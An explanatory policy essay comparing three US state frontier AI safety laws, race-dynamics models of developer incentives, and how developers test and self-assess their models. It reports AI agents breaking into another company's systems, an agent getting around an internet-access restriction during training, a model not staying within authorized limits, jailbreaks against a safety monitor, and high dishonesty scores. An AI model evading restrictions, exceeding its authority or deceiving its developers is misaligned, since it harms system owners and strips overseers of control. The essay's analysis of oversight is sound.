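# Enforcing state frontier AI safety laws: what regulators can do and what developers judge for themselves

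## The three state laws and who enforces them

Frontier AI safety laws require the companies that build the most powerful AI models to plan for catastrophic accidents and misuse, publish their plans, and tell the government when something goes wrong. The United States has no federal law of this kind, but three states do. California has the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), New York has the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), and Illinois has the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Illinois SB 315). The three laws follow the same template and share much of their wording. None of them requires a developer to get government approval before releasing a model.

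### Whom the laws cover and what they require

All three statutes define a frontier model as a foundation model (a general-purpose model that learns from broad data and adapts to many tasks) trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. A single chip performing a quadrillion operations a second would take about 3,000 years to do that many. The count includes later fine-tuning, so a developer can pass the threshold by continuing to train an older model.

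Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are examples. The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, and only they can be penalized for breaking the core duties. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a transparency report and report incidents, but they face no fine under these provisions for failing to do so.

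The laws address catastrophic risk. The enacted text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition therefore excludes harm from a chatbot that gives many people bad medical advice, one at a time, regardless of how many are hurt.

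Each law has four core duties. A large frontier developer must write a frontier AI framework, publish it on its website, and follow it. The framework covers ten topics, including the thresholds at which the developer would consider a model dangerous, the safeguards it applies beyond those thresholds, the security of model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a finished model, so anyone who copies them has the model), and the risks of using a model inside the company. The statutes set the topics, but the developer decides how to address them. New York requires slightly more than California because its frameworks must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic.

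Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report gives basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Deploying a model means making it available to third parties, so a model that only the developer's own staff use needs no transparency report. However, a large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks of such internal use, by default every three months.

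Developers must also report critical safety incidents. These include a theft of model weights that results in injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and large developers may not make false statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt.

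### The three laws side by side

In each state, an agency collects the reports and the attorney general sues over breaches of the core duties. California's reports go to its Office of Emergency Services, and New York's go to an office within the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. In Illinois, the emergency management agency and the attorney general share the job of collecting them.

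The comparison below is based on the enacted texts because many summaries still describe earlier drafts. For New York, it uses the rewritten act published by the State Senate, and for Illinois, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; amendment signed 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
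| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Frontier model | Over 10^26 training operations | Same | Same |
| Large frontier developer | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Same | Same |
| Receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; incident reports also go to the attorney general |
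| Enforces the core duties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Incident deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining, or having facts to reasonably believe, that an incident occurred | 72 hours from having facts to reasonably believe that an incident occurred |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | Same | Same |
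| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |
| Whistleblower rules | No retaliation against safety staff; anonymous internal channel at large developers | None in the act | As in California, with further protection under the state's Whistleblower Act |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Yearly |
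| Power to add rules | No general power; the Department of Technology recommends new definitions to the legislature | The office may adopt rules, including further reporting duties | No general power in the act |

New York and Illinois also require large frontier developers to register. Each developer must file a statement of who owns it and pay a share of the cost of administering the law. The agency that receives the statement can itself impose a penalty of $1,000 a day if the filing is missing or false.

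Even careful summaries get the whistleblower provisions wrong. California's SB 53 requires an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates to the employee who complained. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, wrongly presents the same requirement in Illinois as an advance on California. SB 53's special protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and other employees must rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* mistakenly says the special protection also covers contractors.

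In Illinois, the duties to publish transparency reports and to report incidents have no delayed start, so they begin in January 2027, a year before the state requires anyone to have a framework. This gap matters less because the same companies already need a framework in California.

### How the laws reached this form

The first attempt, California's SB 1047, was much stricter. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, have safety protocols in place before training began, undergo yearly audits by outside assessors, and report incidents within 72 hours. Penalties could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used for training for a first violation, and 30 percent for later ones. Critics said the shutdown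 requirement was technically infeasible and would hinder open-source development, in which a developer releases a model for others to run and modify.

The legislature passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes the veto to objections from the technology industry. Newsom's stated reason was that regulation should rest on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading. Both explanations may be true. He commissioned such an analysis, announcing that leading experts would study frontier models and their risks and help the state devise workable guardrails (Governor of California, 2024).

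The result, the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, appeared in June 2025. Its principle was "trust but verify", meaning that the state should draw on what developers disclose, since they know most about their own models, and outsiders should be able to check those disclosures. In his *SB 53 Signing Message*, Newsom called the report a roadmap and presented SB 53, Wiener's second bill, as building on it.

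SB 53 kept more of the provisions of SB 1047 that rely on trusting developers than of those that verify what developers do. The enacted law dropped SB 1047's shutdown requirement, pre-training requirements and yearly audits, and lengthened the reporting deadline from 72 hours to 15 days. The bill also became weaker as it moved through the legislature. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million in an earlier draft to $1 million in the final text. Earlier drafts would also have let the attorney general update the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers covered. Under the enacted law, the Department of Technology recommends changes, which the legislature must then adopt. Anthropic backed the bill and OpenAI did not endorse it, Fortune (2025) reported. Wiener said the industry's remaining opposition was a sign that the law was "actually doing something", and predicted that audits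 could return under the next governor.

New York's law shrank in a similar way. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that the legislature would enact later, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment of March 2026 repealed the original article and replaced it with one that closely resembles SB 53. It cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The core transparency requirements remained largely intact, as Morrison Foerster also notes, but the amendment removed the ban on unreasonably risky deployment. That ban was the only provision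 that would have set a standard for the model itself, and not only for the developer's plans, reports and adherence to them.

Illinois moved the other way on one point by restoring the yearly independent audit. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

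### Pressure to strengthen the laws, and to override them

By late November 2026, Governor Newsom was seeking to revise California's law. He had convened four experts after a series of cyberattacks by AI agents (models that act on computer systems with little supervision), and he released their recommendations on 18 November. Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) reported that the recommendations would cut the deadline for most incident reports from 15 days to 48 hours. They would also make independent testing mandatory. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that developers of large systems would have to show that they can shut their models down, and that the state could order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. Much of this was also in SB 1047,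 which Newsom vetoed.

Newsom said on 23 November that his administration had drafted the legislation and wanted it passed within 30 days, before he leaves office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). Legislators could not introduce bills until they returned on 7 December. Until a bill passes, SB 53 applies as enacted. California also recently enacted SB 813, which creates a framework for independent verification organizations, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026).

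The federal government has pushed in the opposite direction but has not yet passed a statute. A December 2025 executive order told the federal attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) surveys such efforts and identifies only one state law that the Justice Department and a developer had challenged in court, Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. Colorado rewrote that law before any ruling. The greater threat to the three frontier laws may come from Congress. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would bar new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, which make up nearly all of these laws. In November, one of the bill's two sponsors, Lori Trahan, called for a version that would preserve state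 laws with stronger protections.

California and New York let a developer meet the incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard that the state has designated as equivalent. Illinois lets a developer meet all of its act's requirements this way, but only if the federal standard also requires comparable audits.

### Why the states let developers write the rules

A legislature that wants a safer product can prescribe its design, as building codes do with fire exits, or set a required result and test for it, as with limits on car exhaust. The government must then know which design is safe or how to measure the result. It needs to know less under management-based regulation, which requires a firm to study its own hazards, write a plan for controlling them and follow that plan. The firm breaks the law if it lacks an adequate plan or doesn't follow the one it has.

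California's legislators gave their reasons in the findings that open SB 53. They wanted to "leverage industry expertise", since the people who understand a frontier model best work for the company that trained it. They also called the frontier "rapidly evolving", and a detailed technical rule could be out of date before it took effect. The major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. SB 53 made publishing and following a framework a legal duty, so a developer that abandons its published framework now breaks the law as well as its own promise.

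This choice lets the developer set the standard by which the state will judge it. A developer that promises little and keeps its word may be safer from prosecution than one that promises a lot and falls short. Defenders can answer that published promises can be compared, that false statements are punishable, and that nobody in 2025 knew enough to write a better standard into law. This answer is reasonable, but it assumes that someone outside the company can find out whether it did what it promised. The agencies that receive the reports deal mainly with disasters or banking, and may be too weak to verify them. The developers' own judgments are also open to doubt, because they must assess the danger of their models while racing to release them before their competitors do.

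## Why developers may put speed before testing

The state laws leave a developer to judge the danger of its own model, and a developer with a rival close behind has reasons to judge quickly. Suppose a company has finished training a model and could release it now or test it for two more months. Testing takes staff, money, and computing power that could serve customers or train the next model. To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, testers need custom datasets, outside experts and a copy of the model trained further for the test, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. During those two months, the rival may release its model first and sign up the customers.

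Those two months of testing would lower the chance of a disaster, but the company would get only part of that benefit. The victims of a cyberattack or an engineered disease may never have used the developer's products. The company would suffer too, through lawsuits and lost customers, but it cannot lose more than it owns, and it keeps all the revenue from an early release. Economists call harm to outsiders an externality, and companies usually do too much of whatever causes it, in this case rushing releases.

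Competition adds to the pressure to test less. When one developer gets ahead by cutting back on testing, its rivals cut back too, and it loses its lead. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes this as a collective action problem in which every company spends less on safety than it would like and their relative positions hardly change.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, model this argument mathematically. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety level, wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

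A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how much the team minds losing. If e = 1, a rival's success is as bad to the team as a disaster, and if e = 0, the team doesn't care who wins.

Suppose two teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, and µ and e are both 1. If both choose total safety, each has an even chance of winning, and its prospects are worth 0.50. If one team lowers its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to just under 60 percent, its AI works nine times in ten, and its prospects improve to about 0.54. The other team has the same incentive, so both keep cutting until they reach 0.5. At that point, a team that cut further to 0.4 would again raise its chance of winning to nearly 60 percent, but its AI would fail so often that its prospects would slip from 0.25 to 0.24.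 Raising safety to 0.6 would also reduce its prospects to 0.24. Neither team can gain by changing its safety level alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. The race has halved each team's prospects and raised the chance of disaster from zero to 50 percent, without making either team more likely to win.

With n teams the equilibrium level of safety is µ / (e × n), or 1 if that comes to more than 1.

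| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (µ) | Safety chosen | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 80% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 33% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0% |

More rivals mean less safety. Cutting precautions raises a team's chance of winning by about the same amount however many teams there are, but the downside matters only if the team would have won anyway, and with many rivals it probably wouldn't have.

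Closer rivals have a similar effect when every team knows every other team's capability. At e = 1, the leader can set its safety as high as its lead and still match a rival that takes no precautions. A leader that is 0.6 ahead can set its safety at 0.6, but one that is 0.1 ahead can go no higher than 0.1, where the chance of disaster is 90 percent. For two teams with µ at 1, knowing each other's capability raises the average chance of disaster from 50 to 67 percent.

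These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. In the last row of the table, capability varies more between teams, so skimping on safety helps relatively little, and two bitter enemies both choose total safety. The model also awards a single prize once, while real developers release one AI system after another and can overtake each other. The teams' payoffs leave out harm to outsiders, so in that respect the model is too favorable to them. The model shows that teams which all want to avoid a disaster may still make one likely, but it cannot be used to estimate the danger from any actual company.

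*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of three developers that each bear a third of the danger their speed adds but keep all of the commercial gain from arriving early. To accept a month's delay, a racing developer needs it to remove 33 times as much danger as the three would need if they acted together. Most of that difference comes from the contest for market leadership. But Gan assumes the racing speed and then works out how strong the contest must be to produce it, so the model cannot prove that developers race. The main case also assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. Below about 12 percent, no contest, however strong, produces the assumed speed, and Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10 percent.

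Fudenberg and Koh (2026) are more hopeful about companies' self-interest in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms watch each other and can speed up or pause at any time, and a disaster would end the profits of both. The firms race when the risk is low, hold back without government intervention when it is high, and may do either in between. The model's weak point is the assumption that a disaster would end profits, because an accident that killed 60 people would be a catastrophe under SB 53, yet the developer might well stay in business. Fudenberg and Koh add that firms would find restraint easier to sustain if they bore some of society's losses, which is an argument for liability.

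There is a little evidence on how people behave in such a race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 participants who played in pairs. A safe move advanced a player by one step and an unsafe move by one and a half, but each unsafe move added to the player's own risk of a setback at the end. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, but the players weren't. Players were more likely to make an unsafe move if their opponent had made one in the previous round. Players who had fallen behind also took more risks, though this result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Both patterns come from exploratory work after the planned tests had failed, and the players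 endangered only themselves. It is plausible that people copy a rival's risk-taking, but a second experiment is needed to test this.

### What developers did under pressure

In spring 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without the usual safety report. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, called this an apparent violation of promises to the US government and at international summits. Google later published a six-page model card (a short document on a model's abilities, limits and tests), which Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, called "meager". Google told Fortune that it was "inaccurate" to suggest it had broken its commitments, and that a fuller report would come with the final version. That August, British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, of a breach of trust, and it replied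 that the UK's AI Security Institute and other outsiders had tested the model (Fortune, 2025).

Google may have run all its tests despite the late paperwork but, as Transformer pointed out, nobody outside the company could tell. Now that SB 53 is in effect, a similar delay would probably breach it.

The evidence on testing itself concerns OpenAI. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that the company had recently given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its models, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). OpenAI had tested GPT-4, released in 2023, for six months. Sources told the newspaper that the company wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, and one tester called the shorter period "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The report also said that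 OpenAI had run its most demanding misuse tests, which require extra training of the model, only on older and weaker models, and had sometimes tested an intermediate version of a model instead of the one it released.

OpenAI replied that automation had made testing more efficient and that the intermediate versions were nearly identical to the final ones. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. This may be right, since automated tests can do in a day what used to take people weeks. But automation helps less when an outside group has to learn how a new model behaves. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, said it received an earlier version of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 one week before release. This supports what the newspaper reported about outside testers but doesn't show how long OpenAI's own staff had.

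When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, which sets out its safety rules. Under that version, from April 2025, OpenAI could relax its safeguards if another developer released a highly capable model without comparable ones. To do so, OpenAI would have to confirm what the rival had done, announce the change, judge that the change did not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

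One argument for such a clause is that a careful company protects few people by withholding a dangerous capability that anyone can already get from a careless one. Another is that if every developer met the last condition, none could undercut another. But OpenAI would have to compare its safeguards with another company's without seeing inside that company, and it would have a commercial reason to conclude that its own were stronger.

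Anthropic went further in February 2026. It removed from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the equivalent document, a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic built the new version around published safety plans and risk reports. The change closely resembles the rule in Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. Gan's figures can be used to defend Anthropic's decision in part. If one of three developers slows to the pace that would suit all three, the other two slow only partly, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That is about a quarter of the reduction that a rule binding all three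 would achieve. But 18 percentage points is still a large reduction to give up, if the figures are believable.

### The pauses of 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, however, two developers paused some of their work. OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, in July. OpenAI then suspended the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

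In September an OpenAI agent got around a restriction on internet access during training. The Press Trust of India reported that the company then stopped other training and testing in which its most capable models could use software tools. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. Reuters, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests.

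People at the top of the industry also asked for a way to slow down. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of leading technology companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier", according to CNA's *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They signed as individuals, but both companies responded favourably. Anthropic said its own research pointed to the need for such tools, and OpenAI said the world would need to slow AI progress "at some point in the future".

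The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that, according to the statement, every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. This agrees with the race models. The statement did not ask for a pause, and its signatories did not agree on a remedy. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but he signed because he thought a planned response would be better than a panicked one.

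In September, Amodei published a plan for slowing development, and the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on one Saturday, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI also put off its stock market listing for the year while it continued its safety work.

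Defenders of the companies can argue that these decisions cost money and no regulator ordered them. Companies may therefore already have reason to be cautious, to protect their reputations, keep customers and avoid lawsuits. OpenAI's decision to shelve a model is the best evidence for this view, because the company acted on test results before the public had access to it. A business that uses an AI agent wants it to stay within its instructions, so a model that exceeds them is a bad product as well as a dangerous one.

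The same argument fails when the people harmed aren't the customers. A model that helps one user in ten million to make a weapon is just as good a product for the others. Nick Reese, a former technology official at the Department of Homeland Security, suggested to the Los Angeles Times that AI companies should measure success as airlines do, by how long they have gone without a crash. But airline passengers learn of every crash and know they could be in one themselves. Users of an AI model can't see how long its developer spent testing it and usually have no reason to ask.

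The timing also weakens the defenders' case. The training pauses followed intrusions, and even the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra came after two months of bad publicity, so nobody can tell whether OpenAI would have done the same a year earlier. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that scientific rivals can sometimes restrain themselves, as biologists did over new DNA techniques at the Asilomar conference in 1975, but that commercial rivals rarely do. It cites Boeing, which hid the limitations of the 737 Max while trying to catch up with Airbus. Critics also doubt the oversight that the AI companies have in mind. According to América TeVé's *Anthropic y OpenAI alertan sobre la seguridad de IA*, Conrad Stosz, who used to run the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, observed that the companies were promising to write their own audit terms and choose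 their own evaluators, and were not asking for more supervision by the center, which could provide it.

On balance, the record suggests that companies respond strongly to incidents that embarrass them. It offers much less evidence about whether they would delay a release when nothing had yet gone wrong and a rival was about to launch.

### What a rule for everyone could change

In the two-team example, each team's prospects are worth 0.25 once competition has had its full effect and 0.50 if both take total precautions. Both would be better off under a law that forced them to be careful, and each could support such a law while refusing to be careful alone. The best argument that safety regulation can help the companies it binds is that it removes their fear that a rival will exploit their caution. An executive can therefore call for regulation and weaken a voluntary pledge in the same year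 without being a hypocrite.

The three state laws do this only in part. They impose a common rule on publication, so no developer gains by being late with its transparency report. They set no common level of testing, so one company's framework may promise two months of tests and another's two weeks, and both can obey the law. A clause about competitors is also compatible with these laws, because a developer that relaxes a safeguard under such a clause is still following its framework.

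The laws also do not limit speed. Gan examines what happens when every developer must spend more of its computing power on safety but can still set its own pace. Raising the safety share from 5 to 25 percent lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 54 percent. The chance would fall further, but the developers respond by racing harder, raising the share they spend on research from 50 to 75 percent. If they choose their pace jointly, with the same safety share, the chance is about 4 percent. The numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that a law on safety practices can reduce the danger considerably without ending the race.

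The legislators who wrote the three state laws seem to have reached a similar view. In September 2026, Scott Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois asked the leading developers to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework with independent checks, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They said the framework would not replace government action, and that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

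A common rule also eases competitive pressure only among the companies it covers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the danger of falling behind competitors. A state legislature can't bind a laboratory in China that does no business in the United States, and developers can point to that laboratory whenever a rule starts to burden them.

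Theorists disagree about whether publishing more would ease the race between developers. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams that know how close their rivals are take less care. Fudenberg and Koh conclude nearly the opposite. They find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress until they deploy a model, because one firm can build up a lead before the other responds. The results differ because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose once and cannot react. Real developers react to each other all the time, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is probably the better guide. If so, the public reports that the state laws require come rather late, since a developer may by then have used the AI model internally for months.

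A rule changes the race only if somebody notices when a developer breaks it. In the two-team example, if a law requires total safety from both teams and one secretly drops to 0.9, its prospects rise from 0.50 to about 0.54, while the obedient team's fall to about 0.40. If the obedient team suspects this, it will cheat too. Gan similarly argues that when everyone else keeps to an agreed pace, a developer can still improve its odds by secretly moving ahead.

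A shortened test is harder for outsiders to detect than a missing safety report. When Google released a model without a safety report, reporters could check its website and see that there was none. But if a developer tests a model for four days when its framework promised four weeks, the finished model looks the same to users. The public learned about OpenAI's shorter tests only because eight people talked to a newspaper.

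## How developers write and assess their own safety rules

A developer that tests a model for just four days breaks the law only if its own framework promised longer testing. The developer also runs the tests, interprets the results and publishes the account of them. In this self-assessment, the developer judges how dangerous its model is and whether its safeguards are sufficient.

By contrast, a company that self-certifies formally states that it meets a rule, and the authority accepts the statement without an outside check. Aviation regulators come close to this when they delegate approvals to a manufacturer's own engineers. Someone other than the company usually wrote the rule, so an investigator can later check the statement against it. The three state laws require a developer to write its own rule, follow it and not mislead anyone about it, but they don't require a formal declaration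 that its model is safe. On most safety questions, an investigator can therefore judge the developer only against its own text.

### From the threshold to the published report

SB 53 regulates self-assessment mainly by requiring developers to describe it. According to the legislative digest on CalMatters, the framework "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" each required topic.

| Step | What SB 53 requires | What the developer decides |
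|---|---|---|
| Setting thresholds | A description of how it defines and assesses them | Which capabilities count, and how much is too much |
| Testing | A description of how it uses outside evaluators | Which tests to run, for how long and how hard to push the model |
| Reading the results | A summary in the transparency report | Whether the model has crossed a threshold |
| Judging safeguards | A description of how it reviews them before deployment or extensive internal use | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
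| Publishing | The framework and reports, with a description of any redactions | What to summarize and what to redact |
| Revising | A yearly review, and a published justification within 30 days of a material change | Whether to strengthen or weaken its promises |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows how much developers judge for themselves. It tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if it significantly increases an existing danger, and "Critical" if it creates a new kind of danger. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and also during development for a Critical model.

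OpenAI wrote these thresholds to prevent "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. SB 53 sets a lower bar for catastrophic risk, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A threshold that fits OpenAI's definition can therefore miss a disaster that the legislature wanted to prevent. The statute also lists nuclear and radiological weapons, but OpenAI only researches those capabilities and has set no High or Critical level for them. It argues that much of the necessary knowledge is classified and the materials are hard to get. That may be a good reason, but OpenAI does not need any state official to agree with it.

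Test results also depend on how hard testers try to draw out a model's abilities, which specialists call elicitation, because a model may refuse a dangerous request or give up halfway. A company that wants a low score can get one by making little effort. OpenAI promises to test at the highest settings, with the best available tools and a version of the model that rarely refuses. It also treats any result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

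OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for a coding model released that February, illustrates how much a tester's effort can affect the results. Irregular, an outside security company, found that the model often asked for hints or quit, despite instructions not to, and restarted it when it did. A less persistent tester would have been more likely to underestimate the model. In its own biology tests, OpenAI counts refusals as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, so that a model doesn't seem incapable just because it is cautious. SB 53 doesn't require either of these good practices.

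A developer can also decide that a model needs no new assessment. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes a case from February 2026, when Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated mode scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its framework to run an evaluation after "a material increase in performance". A spokesperson first said that the evaluations of the older model applied, and later that Google had run additional ones. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on this new model. Google may well have tested it properly, but for that week users had to rely on Google's statements.

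Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that files complaints against developers, so her article is an advocate's account. Her best evidence about how a conflict of interest can affect the way developers read results comes from Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy. He said the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Crossing a threshold could have forced a slowdown while competitors kept going. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls as a result.

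Companies do not always choose the convenient reading of their test results, as OpenAI's rating of GPT-5.3-Codex shows. The model passed OpenAI's preset thresholds on three sets of cybersecurity tests, and in simulated networks it completed 12 of 15 attack scenarios, compared with 8 for its predecessor. OpenAI wrote that even excellent results on all three sets would not prove High capability, because the tests lacked active defenders and other features of real targets. It treated the model as High anyway because it could not rule that out. Sam Altman, its chief executive, was less guarded and called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", Fortune (2026) reported.

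At OpenAI, senior management decides whether safeguards are good enough after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of the company's own leaders. A committee of the board provides oversight. For GPT-5.3-Codex, testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get a model to answer every request in a forbidden set. They submitted 21, of which six worked completely and 14 partially. The UK's AI Security Institute needed about ten hours to build one that succeeded on 78 percent of the test requests within 200 attempts. OpenAI released the model, reasoning that the monitor the jailbreaks targeted was only one layer of protection and that the company could still catch and ban abusers.

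That decision is defensible, but no result would have legally obliged OpenAI to decide otherwise unless its own framework required it to. The legislature wrote in its findings, reproduced by ETO AGORA, that safety depends partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. But findings explain a law's purpose, and the law itself does not require developers to take due care.

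When the developer publishes its documents, it may redact them to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. These grounds are sensible, because a complete account of a weapons test could help someone build the weapon. The developer must describe the nature of each redaction and keep the unredacted text for five years, according to JD Supra's *California SB 53*. But the developer decides what falls under these grounds, and no official has to approve the redactions first.

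A developer can also omit a great deal without redacting anything. SB 53 requires only a summary of its risk assessments, and leaving details out of a summary creates no redactions that the developer would have to explain. In its system card, OpenAI summarizes an internal report on the safeguards and says the complete report contains details that attackers could use. Readers can't tell whether the full version also contains details that would only embarrass the company.

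Finally, the developer can change the rule. ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger federal legislation, objects that a company can drop a commitment by publishing an updated policy. The company must justify a material change, but nobody has to accept the justification. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, removed specific capability thresholds from its draft framework before publishing the final version in August 2025. Its Grok 4 model, released that July, had already exceeded the draft's cybersecurity thresholds.

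The final version did include a limit on dishonesty. According to Gallagher, xAI promised not to deploy a model with a dishonesty rate above 50 percent on the MASK test, and a week later released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent. The company said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. SB 53 was not yet in force, so the state could not have acted.

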